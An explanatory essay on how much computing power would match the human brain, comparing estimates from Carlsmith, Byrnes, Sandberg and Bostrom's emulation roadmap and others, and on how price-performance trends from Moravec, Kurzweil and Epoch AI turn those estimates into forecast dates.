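The limit method uses the brain's power consumption to set an upper limit on its irreversible operations. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends only on the temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2016, Sandberg divided this by the minimum energy at body temperature, which he took to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, and concluded that the brain can perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The standard formula gives a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules at 37 degrees Celsius, which would lower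 the limit to about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that each operation a computer needs corresponds to at least one bit erased in the brain. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight. Even if the assumption holds, the result is only an upper bound, and probably a very high one. By one 1998 estimate, synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Byrnes gave the example of a neuron, which uses a lot of energy to send a spike down its fibre, moving a bit from one place to another without computing anything.

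The communication method infers how much the brain computes from how much information moves around it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimated the brain's traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS), assumed the same ratio of traffic to arithmetic as in a handful of computers, and arrived at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly and hadn't vetted the numbers. The method's weak point is the assumed ratio. If the brain moves more information per calculation than computers do, which seems plausible for an organ with a thousand or more connections per neuron, the estimate is too high. Because the method measures communication, it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the brain computes.

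### What "enough" means

Carlsmith concluded, mainly from the mechanistic method, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain. He put the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These two estimates are compatible with a 40 percent chance that the requirement lies between 10^15 and 10^21. For the type of brain model that best fitted his evidence, his median was also around 10^15, so he thought such a model about as likely to need more than that as less.

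"Enough" here means enough for any cognitive task that a human brain can do. His examples included taking up to an hour to write code that solves a complex problem described in English, and taking up to a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*. He defined a task by its inputs and outputs, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious or works like a brain. Learning a new skill over a long period also counts as a task, so his estimate had to include learning.

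The conclusion also assumes the right software, and enough memory and bandwidth to keep the computer's arithmetic circuits in full use. Carlsmith warned that his figures therefore can't be used to determine which actual computers could match a person.

The 10^15 figure is also not an estimate of the minimum a computer needs. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a good estimate of what the brain does would also be close to that minimum. Carlsmith didn't investigate this. Overall, he was more convinced by the arguments that less than his range is enough than by the arguments that more is necessary.

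Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, described the probabilities as subjective levels of confidence. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computation would match the brain, and he suspected that the experts he had reached leaned towards low figures. Some of them assumed that a simple model of the neuron is adequate until shown otherwise, while others started from the assumption that all the biology matters. Because there is so little decisive evidence, these starting assumptions can determine the estimate.

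### Whether a signal is a useful operation

Counting signals may overstate the brain's computing even if every number in the formula is right. Byrnes gave the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. Someone who estimated the difficulty of multiplication by counting the calculator's signals would be estimating the difficulty of the slower method.

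In December 2025 he added an example from video games. A programmer who tried to reproduce the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, with perfect accuracy found that a 3-gigahertz PC could barely keep up. Yet in the 1990s, less faithful programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. Judged by clock speed alone, perfect accuracy required about 120 times as much computing power.

Byrnes started from 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second and allowed one operation for each, because at least some of what a neuron does with its inputs looks like simple logic. That gave him 10^14 FLOP/s, which he called a very conservative upper bound. He also thought that a program using the brain's learning methods directly, without simulating neurons, might need about 100 times less computation, though he admitted that he was stating this without justification. He left this saving out of his headline figure.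 Including it would lower the estimate to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s.

On this basis, he estimated a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. Its graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He assumed that researchers already knew how to build the AGI and had spent a few years making it efficient. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts for a similar question was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 3,000 times his bound.

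The calculator argument is sound, but it helps only people who know what the device computes. Someone who knows that a calculator multiplies can ignore its transistors. Nobody knows what most of the brain computes, and recording more signals may not be enough to find out. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe everything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out how the chip processes information. Counting signals is useful because it doesn't require understanding them, but the count may include a great deal of work that a better program could avoid.

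Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, estimates that it performs 10^14 to 10^15 low-precision operations per second, close to Carlsmith's central figure. He disagreed with Byrnes mainly about memory. Byrnes had argued that an adult's knowledge would fit into about 10 gigabytes, so most of the brain's 100 trillion synapses must be storing the same information many times over. According to Byrnes, Cannell replied that this repetition reduces the computation needed, because a program has to do more work each time it uses compressed information. If so, a programmer can't simply remove the extra synapses as waste.

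Byrnes answered by comparing the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which stores its knowledge compactly. He assumed that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, a thought takes 3 × 10^12 operations. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10^11, so compact storage didn't seem to have made it less efficient than the brain. But each run produces only about one word. If a thought takes ten words, GPT-3 needs about as many operations as the brain, so the comparison is inconclusive.

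In 2024, Byrnes raised his limit for memory to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He didn't think this changed his conclusion, but the higher limit casts some doubt on it, because he had assumed a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

One commenter on the post accepted 10^14 signals per second but concluded that a graphics card would need about 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the post's estimate. The card reaches its full speed only when it multiplies complete grids of numbers, and most entries in a grid of the brain's connections would be zero. The commenter estimated that the grid would have at least 10^15 entries and that the card would have to go through them 100 times a second. The program would also have to fetch about a byte from memory for every signal, or 10^14 bytes a second, which is a hundred times what an RTX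 4090 can deliver.

More recent estimates also differ. The 2025 brain-architecture model that gives its results at double precision starts at 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16.

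## How much biological detail has to be computed

The estimates in the last section mostly count signals between neurons and leave out what happens inside each neuron. Forecasters who include more of these internal processes get much larger numbers. Published figures for the human brain run from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, and simulating every molecule would take about 10^43. Better counts of neurons and synapses wouldn't remove most of this spread, because the forecasters are modelling different levels of biological detail.

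The largest figures are mostly for emulation, which *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguished from imitating only a brain's outward behaviour. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

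This still doesn't settle how much computing an emulation needs, because a brain has causes and effects at every scale, down to single atoms.

### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, uses a scale of eleven levels adapted from one that John Fiala introduced there. Level 1 is classic AI, with no neurons, and level 11 is quantum physics. For the levels in between, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things a model has to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. The table gives their results for a human brain running in real time and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power.

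| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, states of synapses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
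| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

The two columns of dates differ because computing per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million makes the dates about 19 years earlier for ordinary computers and about 11 years earlier for supercomputers.

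In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that parts of an early emulation might need level 8 or 9. Levels 4 to 6 alone span a ten-million-fold range in computing power, and the projected dates for reaching it run from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough.

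### Neurons as points

The simplest model that produces spikes treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Estimates based on counting signals implicitly use a model like this.

The roadmap's figure for level 4 is higher than most of those estimates because it updates all 10^15 connections every millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived. At one operation per update, this comes to 10^18 FLOP/s. (The table in the roadmap lists ten operations, which would make it 10^19.)

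*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) starts from the same kind of count. With 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes a second, a fruit fly's brain needs 10^9 FLOP/s and a honeybee's 10^10. The paper argues that point neurons are almost certainly too simple for an emulation, and that these numbers have to be multiplied by a factor for the computation needed to model each neuron's interior.

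### Branches that compute

Most signals reach a neuron on its dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body. A point neuron is a model without branches, so where a signal arrives makes no difference to its effect. In a real neuron, signals that arrive close together on one branch can reinforce each other and may set off a local spike. The branch can therefore respond to a particular combination of inputs before anything reaches the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that parts of a neuron can act as small neural networks, and thought it possible that no point neuron model can reproduce this.

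To include the branches, modellers divide the neuron into short sections called compartments. Each has its own voltage, and the program calculates the currents through its ion channels and between it and its neighbours. With the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, one compartment takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, or 1.2 million per second. The cost of a neuron then depends on how finely the modeller divides it:

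- With five compartments, a neuron takes 6 million operations per second, and 10^11 neurons take 6 × 10^17.
- With 10,000 compartments, or roughly one per synapse, a neuron takes 12 billion, and 10^11 neurons take 1.2 × 10^21.

The roadmap gives two other figures for a brain with 10,000 compartments per neuron, and both seem to be mistakes. The 10^22 in the table of levels appears to count a full millisecond of computation at every tenth of a millisecond. The 1.2 × 10^18 in a list of published estimates at the back treats the computation per millisecond as the computation per second. Corrected, both figures are about 10^21, which would make the level 5 dates four to six years earlier.

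It isn't clear that a model of a neuron needs anywhere near 10,000 compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a review which found that models with only a few compartments can do most of the computing that neurons are known to do for particular tasks. The possible exception was some processing in dendrites, which is the point in dispute.

In 2015, a deep-learning researcher reached almost the same total by a different method. He compared each neuron to a convolutional network, a type of neural network that recognises images by passing small filters over them. A branch of the neuron filters the signals it receives over several moments, and a local spike works like the step in which the network keeps only the strongest responses. He calculated filter sizes for the main types of neuron in the cerebellum and estimated 1.075 × 10^21 operations per second for the brain. He considered this a lower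 bound because it left out proteins, genes and much else.

He then compared it with the fastest supercomputer of the time, which reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a test that, like most real programs, involves moving a lot of data. Closing the gap would take 21 doublings, which would finish in 2053 at 1.8 years each, or in 2078 at three years each, his estimate for the connections between processors. He also gave a date of 2037 under Moore's law, but that requires a doubling about once a year, and the usual two years would give 2057. He thought dates after 2080 were more realistic.

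Using this figure as a requirement for intelligence is a problem because, by his own account, the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing, while the cortex carries out almost all of its important functions. If that is right, most of the 10^21 operations have little to do with what people usually mean by matching a human brain. And the figure is a lower bound only if the brain's work takes as many operations as the convolutional networks he compared it to.

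### Chemistry and single molecules

A spike lasts about a millisecond, but chemical processes in neurons last from less than a millisecond to weeks. These processes change how readily a neuron fires and how strong its synapses are, so a model without any of them would have trouble learning. Sandberg and Bostrom likened a brain emulation whose synapses can't change to a severely confused person who can't form new memories.

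About 200 chemicals take part in strengthening and weakening synapses. But many of them may be backups for a few core functions, and a model might only have to reproduce those functions. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a single number per synapse is too simple, and that a handful of numbers would cover most of what experimenters have observed. They didn't know whether a model also has to include the full chain of reactions.

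Their figure for level 6 assumes that it does. They divided the brain into 10^16 compartments, tracked 100 substances in each, and allowed 1,000 operations for every update and 10,000 updates a second:

10^16 × 100 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10^25 FLOP/s

This estimate is probably far too high even for a simulation that includes all the chemistry, because many concentrations don't change noticeably in a tenth of a millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out elsewhere in the roadmap that changes in gene activity take minutes to hours and can be simulated in longer steps. Updating the same 10^18 concentrations once a second would take 10^21 FLOP/s, about as much as the detailed model of the branches. Some substances change quickly and would still need short steps, so the true requirement is between these two figures.

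For single molecules, the roadmap assumes 10^25 molecules and 10^15 updates a second, which leads to 10^43 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom also listed two earlier estimates based on molecules. Paul Thagard (2002) argued that the brain might have as many computing elements as protein molecules, up to 10^17, which corresponds to 10^23 FLOP/s. Jack Tuszynski (2006) got 10^28 by treating the building blocks of microtubules as bits that switch every nanosecond or so. The roadmap places Tuszynski's estimate at level 10, but it is 10^15 times smaller than the 10^43 figure for that level because it counts only the switching of one structure instead of simulating the motion of everything in the brain.

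Both estimates show how large the count becomes if behaviour depends on each molecule, but neither is evidence that it does. One of the lowest figures on the list, 2 × 10^12 "synaptic operations" per second, equals 50 billion neurons firing 40 times a second. It leaves out the same estimate's figure of 20,000 synapses per neuron.

### Current requirements

The 2025 report's estimates are much closer to the bottom of the scale. It estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the neuron is modeled as a point or as five compartments. If a human neuron needs the same, 86 billion of them need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Human neurons may well need more, since the number of synapses per neuron varies by species.

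Max Schons, who led the project, gives higher speeds in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026), an essay on the same research. The essay puts a simple neuron at 1 to 10 million operations per second, or about 10^17 to 10^18 for a human brain. But a footnote puts the whole human simulation at about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The memory figure agrees with the report's, but the speed is at least ten times what his per-neuron figures imply. For the mouse, his speed is 50 to 100 times the report's. He may have allowed for chips being idle most of the time while data is fetched, but he doesn't explain the difference. Even for simple neurons, these numbers are uncertain by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

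Both sources regard moving and storing data as a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected arithmetic to be the bigger obstacle. They forecast that $1 million would buy enough memory for a level 5 emulation in 2019, but enough speed only between 2033 and 2068. But they did notice that the amount of memory a dollar buys was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, while the time to fetch data from memory took about 19 years to improve by as much. A computer might therefore be able to hold a brain model long before it could read through the model fast enough to run it.

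In an extreme case that Carlsmith mentions, Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in one of his brain simulations, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. A shortage of memory can thus add arithmetic that an estimate in FLOP/s alone doesn't include.

### Does a complicated neuron mean a higher requirement?

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London used a deep neural network, which passes its input through several layers of simple units, to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated cortical neuron. One might infer that a brain needs as much computing as 86 billion such networks, which would make estimates that treat each neuron as a single unit far too low.

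The neuron that the network imitated was itself a biophysical simulation running on a computer. If the network takes more computing than that simulation, a programmer can run the simulation instead, so the size of the network can't raise the computing requirement above that of the simulation.

The size of the network also depends on what it is built from. Layers of simple units can imitate almost anything, but they may be an inefficient way to imitate a neuron. By Izhikevich's own comparison, his two-equation model reproduces 21 features of real firing, while the Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduce 19 and need nearly a hundred times as much computation. Someone who knew only the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would therefore have greatly overestimated the computation those firing patterns require. The branches might also have a substitute that needs as little computation, but the comparison doesn't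 show this because it covers only current entering the cell body.

The amount of detail needed also depends on how accurate the imitation has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that a circuit of only three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two copies behave differently. No model can therefore follow a particular brain exactly for long. But the brain works despite being full of random noise, so they suggested that a model could be good enough if its errors are smaller than that noise.

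This fits a more general idea they called scale separation, which is that a large-scale process can sometimes be predicted without following the small-scale events beneath it. An engineer can work out what a computer will do from its logic operations, ignoring the electric currents in its circuits. This fails in a turbulent fluid, because small movements keep changing the large ones. An emulation is feasible only if the brain has such a separation at some level, and nobody has established which level that is. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron, which suggests that averaging over groups of neurons can lose something important. It doesn't show that a model needs anything inside the neuron beyond what determines when it fires.

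A computer may be able to match what a brain does without simulating every detail the brain relies on. If the branches of a neuron help the brain recognise faces, a matching program must also recognise faces, but it can do so without simulating the branches. This is the main reason Carlsmith's estimates are so far below the upper levels of the roadmap.

However, branches that do useful computation let the brain get more out of each neuron, so a network of 86 billion point neurons might be less capable than a brain with the same number of cells. Christiano may also be right that, for some tasks, a program can't do much better than the brain's own methods. On balance, complicated neurons seem a good reason to take estimates above 10^17 more seriously, but not to treat 10^21 as a minimum.

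### Testing which details matter

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model with the actual wiring of a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons. As Schons describes it, the model computed each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of its connections, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing taste neurons, activity spread in roughly the pattern seen in real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming.

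So wiring and very simple neurons can be enough for some behaviour. But the researchers had silenced most of the simulated brain to keep it from interfering, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate. Any of these abilities might depend on biological details the model leaves out.

A neuron may need a protein to fire normally, but a model can represent normal firing without the protein. Similarly, a car stops without oil, but a program that predicts how cars move through traffic doesn't have to simulate oil. So even if removing a substance from an animal changes its behaviour, that wouldn't show that a model of its brain has to include the substance.

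Sandberg and Bostrom proposed simulating the same piece of brain at several levels of detail, starting with the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour changes noticeably. This would show which details affect the model's behaviour. How well the findings apply to the animal depends on how accurate the most detailed model is, and so far no such model has passed a thorough test.

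A more convincing experiment would test a simple model and a detailed one against the same living animal. Researchers would fit both to the animal's wiring and recorded activity, then use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see which model better predicts its behaviour. If the simple model kept failing as the data improved, and adding active branches or a particular chemical signal fixed it, that would be strong evidence that the added detail matters for that behaviour. If both models did equally well, the behaviour could be modelled without the extra computing.

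Interventions like these matter because different circuits can produce the same activity, so a model can match every recording of an undisturbed brain and still have the wrong mechanism. The 2025 report recommends collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies to find out which details an emulation needs.

The data for this are still scarce. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain, and the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, cover roughly half of them. Zebrafish research is further along in one respect, because researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval fish while it behaved, then scanned the same brain to map its wiring. Schons expected the finished map in 2026.

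The tests would also have to last long enough. A model with fixed synapses could pass a test that covers one meal and still fail to learn where the food is. The slow chemistry that adds so much computation at the upper levels of the roadmap may only make a difference over hours or days.

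## Turning a brain estimate into a date

Once a forecaster has a brain estimate, getting from there to a date takes one formula. If price-performance doubles at a steady pace, then

years to wait = doubling time × log2(brain estimate ÷ speed the budget buys today)

The number of doublings needed to close the gap is the base-2 logarithm of the gap. An eightfold gap takes three doublings, a thousandfold gap about ten, and a millionfold gap about twenty.

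In a 1999 Scientific American article, Moravec gave the price of Apple's new iBook laptop as $1,600 and its speed as more than 500 MIPS, so $1,000 bought roughly 300 MIPS. His brain estimate of 100 million MIPS is about 320,000 times as much, or a little over 18 doublings. He also wrote that computing power at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2017 at the 1990s pace, in 2026 at the 1980s pace and in 2036 at the earlier pace.

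Moravec wrote that a typical PC was a million times too slow, and that closing the gap would take about 30 or 40 years at the pace of the time. A million-fold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take only 20 years at the pace of the 1990s. He was probably assuming a doubling every 18 months to two years, although he didn't say so.

### What an error costs

The date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so even a large error in the estimate shifts the date by a limited number of years. A tenfold error adds or removes 3.3 doublings, however wide the gap is. The table shows these doublings in years.

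| Error in the brain estimate | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 7 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 times | 13 years | 20 years | 33 years |

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that errors of orders of magnitude would shift his date by relatively few years, assuming about one doubling a year. At that pace, a hundredfold error shifts the date by seven years, which matters little for whether hardware will match the brain this century but a lot for a prediction that names 2023. At one doubling every two and a half years, the same error shifts the date by 17 years. The bottom row of the table shows the width of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

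An error in the doubling time can move the date further than an error in the brain estimate, because it multiplies the whole wait. Under Kurzweil's growth formula, $1,000 bought 2.5 × 10^9 cps in 2000, so reaching his brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 cps would take 23 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months instead of a year, the wait grows by more than 11 years. To cause the same delay at one doubling a year, the brain estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly 3,000.

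The budget also affects the date, as the brain estimate does. Spending ten times as much brings the date forward by 3.3 doublings, so a $10 million machine matches a brain about 13 doublings before a $1,000 one. At 18 months per doubling, that is about 20 years.

### Kurzweil's growth formula

Kurzweil didn't assume a fixed doubling time. He plotted his 49 machines on a scale on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and got a curve that bends upwards. He fitted this formula to it:

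cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or slightly less than one a day. In 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4. The table gives the doubling time that the formula implies for each year.

| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^-5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
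| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 10 months |

The best-known date comes from the formula reaching 2 × 10^16 late in 2023. If the formula is right, Kurzweil's remark about errors also holds up well. The formula reaches Moravec's 10^14 in 2016 and, in 2031, the 10^19 that Kurzweil allowed for a detailed simulation, so estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000 give dates only 15 years apart.

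Kurzweil supported the accelerating curve with a simple model. In it, the computing speed a dollar buys is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and their knowledge grows faster as computing speed increases. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. He then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to both spending and speed, which makes the doubling time keep shrinking.

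The model doesn't fit the formula very well. In the model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold. Kurzweil put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. A 3.4-fold rise to that level would mean the world spent nearly $300 billion a year on computing in 1900, when the entries on his chart are calculating devices used in the US census. The formula is better regarded as a curve drawn through past data, and no tested theory predicts how long it will hold.

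It is also unclear what kind of computing the formula measures. Kurzweil meant his figures from 2000 onward to count the cheaper neural-network calculations, but the formula has no jump at 2000. Elsewhere in the 2001 essay, he wrote that $1,000 was buying one more MIPS every day. At one doubling a year, $1,000 would have bought about 500 MIPS, or 5 × 10^8 instructions per second. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^9 for 2001, nine times as much, so the forecast started about three doublings ahead of ordinary computers.

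Moravec and Kurzweil both answered the objection that exponential growth must end. Moravec recalled that engineers had predicted the end of progress in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, but that progress had then sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, he pointed to new kinds of switches already working in laboratories. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. He argued that a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limits, as had happened four times before, and that three-dimensional circuits would probably be next.

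These are decent reasons to expect growth to continue, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast it will be, and the 2023 date requires a doubling about every year.

### Measured price-performance since 2000

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compiled the prices and speeds of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs do most AI training. At 32-bit precision, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs common in AI research and 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month. Epoch suspected that the faster figure for AI research partly reflected laboratories choosing better chips over time, and thought a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible.

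Over those 15 years, computing becomes about 70 times cheaper with a doubling time of 2.46 years, and about 26,000 times cheaper under Kurzweil's formula.

One likely reason for the gap is that clock speeds stopped rising at their earlier rate in the mid-2000s. Kurzweil wrote that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 24 months and that the circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled in two years, which is one doubling a year. Without the gains in clock speed, the same shrinking of transistors doubles computing power only every two years.

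Measured trends also depend on what the researcher counts. Bergal (2019), one of the analyses Epoch reviewed, found doubling times for GPUs of 4.4 years at 32-bit precision, 3 years at 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit circuits that multiply and add in one step. Epoch gave the last figure little weight because it rested on nine data points, and Epoch's own data showed no clear difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends. Studies of ordinary processors found doubling times of around 1.6 years in instructions per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap found doubling times of 1.7 years for instructions and 2.3 years for floating-point operations, and was the only study to measure both.

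Kurzweil's later figures show faster growth than Epoch's but slower growth than his formula predicted. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. These figures agree, because his chart ends in 2023 and 11,200 is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years. The formula in his 2005 book predicted an improvement of about 220,000 times over the same period, so by his own count growth fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 20.

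His figures for other periods don't show growth speeding up either. In the same book, he wrote that price-performance rose by a factor of 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, which is a doubling every 18 months. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he put the rise since 1939 at 75 quadrillion times, again a doubling about every 18 months. The 2024 book describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, although in 2001 he had stressed that the line was not straight.

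His figures are probably higher than Epoch's partly because he plots the machine with the best price-performance, whatever its type. The latest machine he mentioned in the 2025 talk is an Nvidia chip. A chart that moves from general-purpose computers to AI chips includes the gain from switching as well as the improvement within each type. This is fair if the question is how much brain-like calculation money can buy, but the switch can't be repeated every few years.

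The next table shows how much the date depends on the choice of trend. Each row starts from the formula's value for 2000 and gives the year when $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second. The dates are illustrations, since the starting value is generous and no single trend held for the whole period.

| Trend | Doubling time | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 14 months, falling to 11 | 2023 |
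| Kurzweil's 2024 figure | 16 months | 2031 |
| AI chips bought in 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 2039 |
| GPUs used in AI research, 2006 to 2021 | 2.07 years | 2047 |
| All GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.46 years | 2056 |
| Best-value GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.95 years | 2068 |

The figure for 2023 to 2025 comes from a newer analysis by Epoch AI, which covers 24 types of AI chip and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance. A forecaster who thinks 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough for a brain could also count the gain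 from shorter numbers, and would get faster growth for as long as chip makers kept moving to lower precision.

The figures use peak rates and the price of the chip without the rest of the server. Google's and Amazon's chips also look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer, because Epoch priced them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners.

The growth was very uneven. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year, a rate that would take 12 years to double it. It then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A forecaster could have put any remaining milestone decades away or returned to Kurzweil's pace, depending on which period they extrapolated from. Moravec and Kurzweil had taken their one-year doubling from the late 1990s, when growth now looks to have been unusually fast.

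Comparing chips over a longer period gives a steadier estimate. Nvidia's GB300 chip of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful by Epoch's measure. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

### Moravec's dates

Moravec described in 2004 how his forecasts had changed. When he wrote his first estimate in 1974, the price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. Intel had begun to make computers on a single chip, and he thought engineers might connect a million of these chips to get the 10^12 operations per second that he then believed a brain needed. With an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, this would take about ten years and a few billion dollars.

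By the end of the 1970s, it was clear nobody would fund an Apollo programme for AI. Moravec now thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. His brain estimate hadn't changed, but he was assuming a much smaller budget.

In the mid-1980s, AI researchers seemed unlikely to get even a supercomputer. For *Mind Children*, published in 1988, Moravec raised his brain estimate to 10^13 and worked out when cheaper machines would reach it. Readers still disagree about the date he gave. *Hans Moravec*, a web page that reposts a passage from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives his projection as 2010 and notes that human-level AI did not exist that year. Others say the book predicted 2028 or 2030.

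Moravec wrote in the book that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. These are dates for hardware, so the book didn't predict human-level AI for 2010. He also wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, or about 2028, and of machines surpassing people in every important way within 50 years.

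His two hardware dates are consistent with each other. They are 20 years apart, and the budgets differ by a factor of 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings, or one every 18 months. In 2004, he remembered the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. At 18 months per doubling, a $10,000 computer would arrive around 2025, so his memory was roughly right. The supercomputer came early. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

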